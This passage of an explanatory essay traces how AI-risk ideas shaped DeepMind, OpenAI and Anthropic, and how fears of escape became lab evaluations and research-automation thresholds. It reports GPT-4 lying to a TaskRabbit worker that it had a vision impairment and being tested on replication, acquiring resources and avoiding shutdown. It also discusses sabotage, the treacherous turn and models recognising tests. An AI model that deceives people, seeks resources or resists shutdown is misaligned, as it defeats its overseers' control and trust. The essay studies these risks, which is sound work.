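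Some of these claims are better supported than others. Mallaby's account confirms the claim about DeepMind's funding. Altman can speak for his own interest in AGI. His 2015 posts show that he took the danger seriously before OpenAI existed, though they recommend Bostrom rather than Yudkowsky. He was also present when the founders decided to start OpenAI, but he didn't explain how Yudkowsky was critical to that decision. Yudkowsky's warnings may have persuaded the founders, or he may have mattered because he had helped to create DeepMind, the company they wanted to compete with.

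The post's tone is another reason for caution. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had publicly blamed Altman and others like him for endangering humanity. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) points out that the post could be read as trolling. Yudkowsky had said on a podcast that he cried alone late at night after OpenAI was created, so Altman was crediting him with something he regarded as a disaster. Altman's claim about who did the most to accelerate AGI could still be true, but it needs better evidence than this post.

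### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Their closest ties were to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with limited time and money. The movement overlaps a good deal with the rationalist community, though many effective altruists care mainly about global poverty or animal welfare.

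The connection goes back at least ten years before the company. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, corresponded with Tallinn about the Singularity Institute's work. Timelines records that Dario Amodei was on their first phone call. Amodei therefore heard Tallinn, a donor, and Karnofsky, a sceptic, discuss the Institute's case long before he ran a lab. Karnofsky remained unconvinced, and in May 2012 he explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute to donors. He objected, among other things, that it had neglected AI that works as a tool and gives advice, rather than as an agent that acts by itself. Drexler later made a similar case for AI services.

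Karnofsky, one of the Institute's best-known critics, came to take the risk much more seriously. He went on to run Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In its notice of the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky has worked at Anthropic since 2025. This is one of the best-documented links between the community and a lab. Legg is another link. He told Patel that he had known Dario Amodei since about 2005 and had talked with him on and off about AGI safety.

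According to Anthropic's announcements, Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried led its second, which raised $580 million in April 2022. Bankman-Fried was then the most prominent donor in effective altruism, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt seven months later. Both men were worried about catastrophic risk from AI, so their motives are easier to guess than Thiel's. Companies such as Amazon and Google, which had ordinary commercial reasons to invest, later put in much larger sums.

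The company has kept its distance from the movement. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism, didn't identify with the term and thought it rather outdated. She may mean exactly that, since plenty of people dislike a label while agreeing with much of what it covers. But her answer is about what she calls herself, and it doesn't contradict the account of the phone call, the shared house and the two funding rounds.

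### The community around the labs

A handful of founders can't account for what thousands of employees believe. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) studied the wider AI safety community, from which the labs recruit. They examined how its members develop and maintain their epistemic culture, meaning their shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge.

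"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" concludes that effective altruists, people who study threats to human survival, and others with overlapping interests have merged into one community with shared values and methods. The paper examines four kinds of activity: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Recruiting people and producing knowledge support each other. For example, a forecast gives a forum something to discuss, the discussion attracts students, and a careers adviser can then point some of them towards a lab. Members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, so they can keep contributing to public debate about AI. Funding also strengthened the community, especially the grants that Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund made in 2022.

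The paper opens with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and only later realises how widely the same community shapes what others think about AI. This route is plausible, but the paper includes no count of how many people took it. By design, it also mostly omits similar communities. Economists and climate scientists also recruit students, share forums and award prizes, so without a comparison it is hard to tell whether AI safety is unusually closed or just young and well funded.

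UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* describes her interest in stories about AI as political artefacts that help determine how governments fund research. The 2024 paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's editors as arguing that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science can publish. The paper's account is therefore likely to be critical. It may still describe the community accurately, and the community may still be right about AI, since people often learn true things from their friends.

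Members of the community have made some of the same criticisms. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked what mistakes the community had made, they mentioned insularity, too little independent thought, too much reliance on theoretical arguments, and helping to start a race between labs. The interviewer had asked them not to defer to other people's opinions, so they may have expressed more disagreement than they would at work. Even so, their criticisms suggest that the community isn't simply passing on a doctrine.

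### Other places to find the idea

The general fear of clever machines is much older than the rationalists. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Turing's 1951 warning that people would feel greatly humbled even if they could keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *Contesting AI Safety* (Tech Policy Press) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more efficient and worked at a higher psychological level.

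The rationalists knew that others had written about these ideas before them. *AI risk bibliography draft* on LessWrong lists books by the roboticists Kevin Warwick and Hans Moravec from 1998 and 1999, and Bill Joy's "Why the future doesn't need us" from 2000. All three appeared before *Creating Friendly AI*. Joy's essay ran in *Wired*, which had far more readers in the technology industry than SL4 ever had subscribers. So when a lab's chief executive says that machines may outgrow human control, a reader can't tell from that statement alone where the idea came from. More specific ideas, such as the treacherous turn, are easier to trace.

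The evidence that Kurzweil influenced DeepMind is particularly good, because Legg names him. Legg told Patel that he first formed his expectations about AGI around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book convinced him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this growth would make algorithms that could use both more valuable, so people would look for them, and each success would make more computers and data worth buying. He expected that during the 2020s developers would be able to train a model on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. By 2011 his forecast for human-level AGI had a mean of 2028, and in 2023 he still gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

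Legg's argument contains a feedback loop that runs through investors, chips and human researchers, and it doesn't require a machine to redesign itself. It held up much better than Yudkowsky's forecast of the same period, which relied on a seed AI. Outsiders have often confused Kurzweil's school with Yudkowsky's. A journalist recalls in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that a 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because the journalist had taken him for a disciple of Kurzweil. But the two schools did meet at the Singularity Summit, which Kurzweil helped to start and where DeepMind's founders later met Yudkowsky.

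Legg, like anyone who trained under his thesis co-adviser Jürgen Schmidhuber, could also have learned about self-improving programs from academic work rather than rationalist blogs. In 2003 Schmidhuber described the "Gödel machine", a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It makes a change only after proving that the change will help it achieve its goal better than continuing to search for another one. This is almost exactly what Yudkowsky meant by recursive self-improvement in 2008, expressed mathematically. The machine is hard to use because most improvements that work in practice can't be proved to work beforehand.

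Science fiction reached more people than any of these writers. Wilks mentions HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Vinge wrote science fiction, and Hassabis identified with Ender Wiggin. Fiction can explain why the escape story feels familiar, but it explains less well why someone at a lab would worry about an AI that behaves perfectly until it is strong enough to misbehave.

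Labs may also have reached these ideas through their own work alone. An engineer whose model writes most of the day's code can wonder what happens when it does the rest, as Good did before such models existed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay, argues that recursive self-improvement is possible, based mainly on benchmarks and the company's own records. It does not mention Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

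The essay's omission of Yudkowsky may not mean much. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote it, quote Thomas Edison and invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, so they don't avoid old ideas on principle. But "recursive self-improvement" had become an ordinary term inside the labs, one that people could use without naming its source. If Ord is right to credit it to Yudkowsky, the phrase goes back to him whether or not Favaro and Clark have read him. They might also have left him out because citing him would be unwelcome in an essay for policymakers. They thank Karnofsky for his feedback, which makes it hard to believe that nobody involved knew the older argument.

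The absence of all four names is only weak evidence that the essay didn't draw on the early writing. As an invented example, suppose a reader starts out 70 per cent sure that it did. Suppose too that such an essay would leave out all four names 80 per cent of the time if it drew on the early writing, and 95 per cent of the time if it didn't. Finding no names should then lower the reader's confidence to about 66 per cent. A citation would have been stronger evidence of familiarity with the early work, but it wouldn't have shown that the essay's conclusion depended on that work, because the figures for code would be the same either way.

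### Warnings that attracted builders

People who warned that AI could destroy humanity helped to start companies that build it. This is partly because anyone who feared a superhuman machine had to believe that someone could build one, and in 2010 few people did. Legg recalls that AGI was a fringe term. DeepMind's first safety hire, in about 2013, had already published on AGI safety, but even he would only work part-time because he feared harming his career. Anyone who wanted to build AGI therefore found colleagues and investors in the same small circle as those who were afraid of it.

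The premise that the first such machine would determine everyone's future also gave worried people a reason to build it before somebody worse did. Musk didn't trust Google with it. The Amodeis later left OpenAI partly over how it handled safety, and each new company gave the others another competitor. According to *Book review*, OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" five months later.

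The early rationalists had themselves set out to build the kind of machine they warned about. DeepMind adopted this ambition, with a different method and much more money.

It is harder to say how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result. Legg told Patel that DeepMind had accelerated AI's capabilities, but he doubted that anyone could work out what would have happened without it. He said that researchers about to publish often find that somebody else has nearly the same result. He also pointed out that DeepMind had nothing to do with ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures on which a neural network from the University of Toronto beat its rivals in 2012. That result, in which Yudkowsky also had no part, drew a great deal of investment into the field.

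If DeepMind had come to look too mainstream to Thiel by late 2012, other investors were probably willing to fund such a company by then. On that reasoning, Yudkowsky's introduction brought DeepMind forward by perhaps two years. The figure could be larger, because DeepMind's early work, which Thiel funded, helped make the idea respectable. It could also be close to zero if Hassabis, who had already won over one wealthy investor at a party, would have found another.

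Legg says in DeepMind's defence that it had an AGI safety group from the start, published on the subject for years and made it easier for others to work on it openly. An AI company whose founders had never heard the warnings might have had no such group. But the group worked inside a company that was trying to build AGI, and when Patel asked whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for capabilities, Legg said he didn't know.

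## How did escape become something labs test for?

Safety researchers needed to turn the story of a machine that escapes into a test that an existing model could pass or fail. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let an outside group test whether the model could gain resources and copy itself without help.

The group was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's nonprofit. Its evaluation team, led by Elizabeth Barnes, later became METR. Kokotajlo and Christiano have both cited METR's measurements as reasons for changing their forecasts.

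### The GPT-4 tests

The system card for GPT-4, the safety document released with the model, explains why OpenAI (2023) tested for power-seeking. OpenAI wrote that the best plans for most objectives include seeking power, because power helps to achieve the objective and to avoid "changes or threats" to it. This argument, known as instrumental convergence, is close to Omohundro's. OpenAI went further and wrote that power-seeking is optimal for most reward functions, a kind of claim that Thorstad has since disputed. Because OpenAI itself gave the old argument as its reason for testing, the argument's influence here doesn't have to be inferred from what a founder once read.

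ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand jobs to copies of itself. The testers wanted to know whether this program could earn money, set up more copies and make itself more robust if it were running on a rented server with a little money and an account for using a language model. They tried it on parts of the problem, such as tricking a particular person by email, installing a language model on a new server, hiding its traces and hiring people online for small jobs. They found it "ineffective" at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

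The result was limited because ARC had only early versions of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune them, which means training them further on the tasks in question. The version OpenAI released could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems, and limits in both areas had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI released the model even though it wrote that ARC would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could judge the model reliably.

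In one famous episode, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model, which the testers had prompted to reason out loud, decided not to admit it and claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC's fuller account is less dramatic because, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out, a person suggested and facilitated actions along the way. The model came up with the excuse, but people had done much to create the situation.

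### Replication without escape

ARC Evals, as the team then called itself, had partnerships with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its first public report gave the idea a definition. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called it "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI system is capable of this to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

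- earn an income, whether honestly as a freelancer or through cybercrime;
- turn that income, or anything else it has, into extra computing power;
- install its weights and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left getting out of the lab off the list, because they wanted the measure to hold even if someone leaked or stole the weights, in which case the model would already be outside. Yudkowsky's box games were entirely about getting out, whereas the evaluators thought the hard part for a model would be supporting itself afterwards.

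They worried about what a system might do after it escaped. It would be hard to set an upper bound on what it could do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies could pay for more copies, improve the software around themselves and perhaps train better successors.

The pilot used four agents, three based on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. Each tried twelve tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The testers chose tasks easier than full replication, so a system capable of full replication should manage most or all of them. The agents completed nine runs, all on the four simplest tasks: finding a password in a set of files, making a phone call through an online service, listing the day's top news stories and looking up a fact on Wikipedia. In the other runs, they got stuck in loops, invented results or gave up. One agent, assigned to make sure it would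 always restart, issued a command that would have shut it down if the program it depended on had been running on that machine.

If an agent fails the easy tasks, that is good evidence that it can't do the hard task they lead up to, but passing them would not have shown that it could. Kinniment and colleagues also declined to extend the result to the next generation of models, which might have better software around them, more suitable training or more computing power.

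### Did the testers find what they put in?

One objection is that a test built from a story will find what the story describes, and the pilot gives this some support. The simplest agent's standing instructions included the ultimate goal to "gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible". When a model refused a task, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to make a plan, then let the model continue from there. This happened ten times in one run, or in about 6 per cent of the agent's actions.

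Omohundro claimed that a chess robot would seek resources even though nobody had asked it to. Testers can't learn whether that is true if they ask a model to seek resources and edit out its refusals. The testers were also familiar with these ideas. Christiano is one of the report's authors, and Soares, of MIRI, commented on a draft.

Kinniment and colleagues answered that they were testing ability rather than inclination. An agent that can't replicate when it is told to and its refusals are overridden can't do so on its own initiative either. Overriding refusals also gave them some idea of what a malicious person might get from a model by training the refusals away. This is a good answer, and the results support it, since a test that could only confirm the story would not have produced 39 failures out of 48.

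But it is a good answer only while the models fail. Once a model passes, testers know that it could replicate but not whether it would. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported no successes in 100 trials of replication tasks, although the model completed some of the steps. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) described AI systems that copied themselves, weights included, onto another machine and ran there. Copying is only part of what the 2023 definition requires, since a copy on a test network doesn't have to pay to keep running.

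The objection is stronger if it claims only that the story determines which dangers people look for. A fictional runaway AI would need money, servers and copies of itself, but a model could do a great deal of harm without copying itself. In an online discussion, a defender of the GPT-4 tests conceded that replication was neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover, and that the testers had picked it because it was directly relevant to some of the simplest takeover stories.

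### From copying itself to doing research

Anthropic turned the idea into a rule in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, if a model reached a given level of ability, Anthropic would need matching safeguards to keep the risk down. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, no company had published such a framework before, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

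All three first versions included replication. OpenAI put it in a category called "model autonomy", alongside the ability to do AI research. Its reason for worrying about AI research was similar to Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes OpenAI's description of a system that "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements". OpenAI feared that the system's abilities could then grow too quickly for people to react.

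Later versions concentrate on research. In summary, the thresholds changed like this:

| Lab | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: early signs of self-replication, meaning success on half of a set of test tasks | July 2026: models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
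| OpenAI | 2023: the model survives and replicates in the wild, or copies itself out past current security, or does original AI research alone | April 2025: a superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: the model acquires resources and uses them to run copies of itself on rented hardware | September 2025: the model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |

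The change was partly in emphasis, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both included AI research from the start. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using replication to trigger stronger safeguards, introduced a threshold for AI research, and kept a checkpoint for models that could do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. GPT-4o's system card, from the same year, reports replication trials and then tests of automating machine-learning work. The model solved 95 per cent of the coding questions from OpenAI's own research interviews when given a hundred tries at each, but failed all ten trials of METR's machine-learning engineering tasks. In 2025, OpenAI moved replication to a list of subjects for further research, without a threshold of its own.

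Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) starts with AI research because it probably suits the strengths of current models and is easier to assess than research in other fields. Faster AI research could also make every other danger in the policy arrive very quickly. Many people in the field share this concern. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That proportion is probably higher than in the field as a whole, because only 25 of the 182 people invited accepted, and the interviewers found some of them by searching for papers on terms such as "recursive self-improvement".

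### The wording in force

Anthropic has rewritten its research threshold several times. In March 2025 it split the threshold into a lower level for automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that even the lower level was getting harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. Two months later it clarified that by "doubling" it meant AI itself improving twice as fast, not researchers becoming twice as productive.

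Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, explains the difference with an example. Suppose a lab normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of gains into one, and because the gains multiply, the result would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Doubling research effort might not achieve this because, as Thorstad argued about computer chips, the next improvement may be harder to find than the last.

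Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. A doubling counts only if automation, rather than more staff or computers, plausibly accounts for much of the difference, and if the trend looks likely to lead to "even greater acceleration" if it continues.

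The threshold also counts a doubling that Anthropic merely expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold on that basis. It relied on its overall rate of progress and on models it had not yet built, and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed it.

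A sensible reason for counting expectations is that benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, so a lab that waits for them may act too late. But outsiders can't check a forecast the way they can check a test result, such as nine successes in 48 runs. Zinner notes that Anthropic doesn't identify the future models in its filing, or state how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

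Meeting a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it used to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The 2026 version separates Anthropic's own plans, which it intends to follow whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful lab stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. Vinge made much the same argument about governments in 1993. For the research threshold, Anthropic's own plans include logging all critical work on AI development, using AI to search the logs for trouble, and submitting its risk reports to outside review. It is also preparing a separate framework on how fast development should go, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic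 Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Measuring the length of a task

The 2023 pilot was poorly suited to forecasting. An agent that gets eleven of twelve steps right still fails the task, so scores can stay near zero for years and then jump. Kinniment and colleagues knew of no evidence that scores on tests like theirs rise smoothly as models grow, and they suggested looking for tasks on which scores do rise smoothly. The time horizon, a measure METR introduced in March 2025, comes closer to doing so.

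METR pays skilled people to do computer tasks that take anywhere from seconds to many hours, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks. Models generally do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50 per cent.

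The curve is a logistic one, which in this case means that the odds of success fall by a fixed factor each time the task doubles in length. If t is the time a person needs and h is the horizon, then

odds of success = (h / t)^b

where b measures how steeply performance drops. Take an invented model with a horizon of one hour and b = 1. On a task that takes a person an hour, its odds are 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. On a 15-minute task they are 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, and on a four-hour task they are 1 to 4, or 20 per cent. To succeed 99 per cent of the time, it would have to stick to tasks that take a person about 36 seconds. The same model therefore has a horizon of an hour, a quarter of an hour or half a minute, depending on how reliable it has to be.

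A time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, so a model with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in three minutes or take all night. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because METR needs a clear way to mark them, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can take over an employee's working day. Charles Foster of METR made a similar point to Transformer about a related set of research problems, which he called an early warning sign because real AI research demands much more.

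A long horizon shows autonomy in the sense of working without supervision. Nobody corrects the model halfway through an eight-hour task, so it has to plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them. The agents of 2023 could not do this and got stuck in loops. A replicating system would need the same abilities, so the measure matters to people who worry about escape.

A model earns its time-horizon score by completing tasks the tester sets, so the score doesn't measure autonomy in the sense of acting against instructions. Two models could have the same eight-hour horizon even if one stops whenever its operator tells it to and the other quietly carries on, because no task in the set involves being told to stop. Telling them apart would require a different test, in which the model has something to gain by disobeying.

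### What survives of the old argument

The worry about losing control carried over into policy documents, as did most of the list of abilities. ARC tested GPT-4 on two behaviors Omohundro expected of his chess robot, avoiding shutdown and gaining resources. It did not test GPT-4 on a third, protecting a goal, and a 2023 model that could barely keep track of its own passwords was a poor candidate for that test.

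The old assumptions about speed have mostly been dropped. In 2001 Yudkowsky told designers to plan for a takeoff that would last weeks or hours and allow no second attempt. A threshold is useful only if there is time between the warning and the danger, so anyone who relies on one assumes something closer to Christiano's view of a slower takeoff. That assumption could be wrong, and Kinniment and colleagues asked for tests during training as well as after it, in case a single generation of models went from below the warning level to dangerous.

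Labs still consider the intelligence explosion, but as something to check for. In the earlier equation dy/dt = m·y^k, let y be the combined gain from computing power and algorithms. The yearly growth rate is then m·y^(k − 1), which rises over time, producing runaway growth, only if k is greater than 1. When Anthropic asks whether a doubled pace is likely to lead to even greater acceleration, it is roughly asking whether k is above 1. Yudkowsky argued for his answer from the history of brains and tools, while Anthropic has to estimate it from its own records. Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one, which is far slower than anything Yudkowsky had in mind.

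The treatment of goals has changed the most. The 2023 definition of replication covers both an AI that wants to spread and one that a criminal has told to spread. The research thresholds don't mention goals. Anthropic deals with them in a separate part of the 2026 policy, on misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what their developers intended. It describes a system that people rely on heavily, with access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for deception, which could commit sabotage "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". Unlike Bostrom's argument, the policy doesn't assume that almost any goal would lead to sabotage. It recommends that developers make a strong case that their systems won't commit it, at first by showing that the systems can't and later with evidence that they aren't inclined to.

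This AI stays inside the company where it already works. It could influence how its successors learn and what evidence people see about their safety, so it has less reason to leave than the AI in the box did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues separately that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive hidden misalignment. The report lists several limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. That would weaken the second argument in particular, because it would leave open the possibility of Bostrom's treacherous turn.

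## What do labs now say about AI building AI, and is it borne out?

A threshold for automated AI research is useful only if somebody measures how much of the research AI already does. Labs have begun to publish such measurements, along with claims about where AI research is heading. Most of the measurements help show whether AI is speeding up the work, but far fewer help show whether that speed-up leads to further speed-ups, which an intelligence explosion requires.

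Sam Altman made one of the more modest claims in a June 2025 blog post called "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that people were already using AI tools to create better AI. He granted that this wasn't the same as a system updating its own code by itself, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". It would not have met Yudkowsky's 2008 definition, because people were still doing the improving. A year later, Anthropic published figures on AI's role in building AI.

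### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark, who wrote the essay, warn that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code, not their quality. Review has also become a bottleneck because engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change first.

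Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that a model called Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises basic questions about the poll, such as what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

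There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In early 2025 METR timed programmers on real tasks and found that they took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). METR (2026) thinks it likely that AI now helps programmers more than it did then, but its newer data are very weak evidence of how much. It had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its staff survey provided, in METR's view, little evidence about the overall risk.

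Tests with a fixed goal give clearer results. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Claude became far better at this kind of work within a year, but Anthropic can't necessarily train its products 52 times as fast, because the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is. As with Yudkowsky's optimizing compiler, speeding up a program is a one-time gain unless the faster program helps someone find the next improvement.

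Claude can also run a whole project if people choose the problem. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a team of Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

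People are still better at deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off on an unhelpful detour, showed a model the session up to that point, and asked it for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Mythos Preview won 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Anthropic's best model of November 2025. These figures don't show that models generally choose better than people, because the researcher had chosen poorly in every case. Across 127 moments in which the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

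If every decision resembled one of the two sets, more than two-thirds of the researcher's decisions would have to be detours for the model to do better overall. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is still informative because both models faced the same cases, but the sample is small and the grader was also Claude.

The essay also relies on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Favaro and Clark write that it now doubles about every four months, down from seven. Their three examples don't show this speed-up. Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. The horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second. The trend across all companies' models may still have sped up, but it is getting hard to track. METR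 could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of METR's tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report that public models are getting harder to measure.

Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures:

- Progress stalls, perhaps because good judgement doesn't come from more computing power and data, or because chips and electricity run short. They think this is unlikely.
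- AI does most of the work, while people go on setting directions and judging results. They think the evidence points here.
- AI designs its own successors, and only the supply of computing power and the speed of finding more efficient methods limit the pace.

In June 2026 Anthropic thought the likely future would resemble a very successful version of Engelbart's team, not Good's explosion. People would have extraordinary tools, and progress would be limited by what the tools couldn't do. Favaro and Clark argue that the gains would still compound, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is good at that. They offer less evidence that the gains would compound than that the tools help people.

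### OpenAI and the September paper

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. Noam Brown of OpenAI has called AI research by AI models the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell. Noah Smith reproduces a post about that remark in his introduction to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). OpenAI is therefore trying to bring about the feedback loop, though its priorities are not evidence that it has succeeded.

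More than 20 researchers wrote the September paper. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Clark of Anthropic. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that all of them wrote in a personal capacity. The researchers warn that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion that compresses years of progress into months or less.

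The phrase is Good's, but the paper describes a different mechanism. Good's argument required a machine that designs machines better than any person can. In the paper, an AI only has to be about as good as human researchers to start the process, because a lab can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. These AI researchers would help build better AI, which would enlarge the workforce again.

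According to Anthropic figures in the paper, AI completed 26 per cent of the company's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. If these are shares of the hours that people would otherwise have spent, and nothing else changes, the same staff would get through about 1.35 times as much work (1 / 0.74). For the lab to double its pace, they would also have to do the remaining work about one and a half times as fast, with AI as an assistant.

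A rise from 1 to 26 per cent in five months is steep, but two points fit almost any curve. If the rise continued in a straight line, AI would be doing all of the work by about November 2027. If it followed the S-shaped curve that new technologies often do, it would pass 90 per cent in January 2027. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Clark et al. are more cautious, writing that some tentative extrapolations would have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028.

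They also say that an explosion is far from certain. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, lists the obstacles they name: too little computing power, work that is hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Until recently, nearly all the evidence came from the labs. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, what outsiders know about automated AI research depends almost wholly on patchy information that companies volunteer. In November 2026 METR published the first detailed outside check on Anthropic's pace.

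METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

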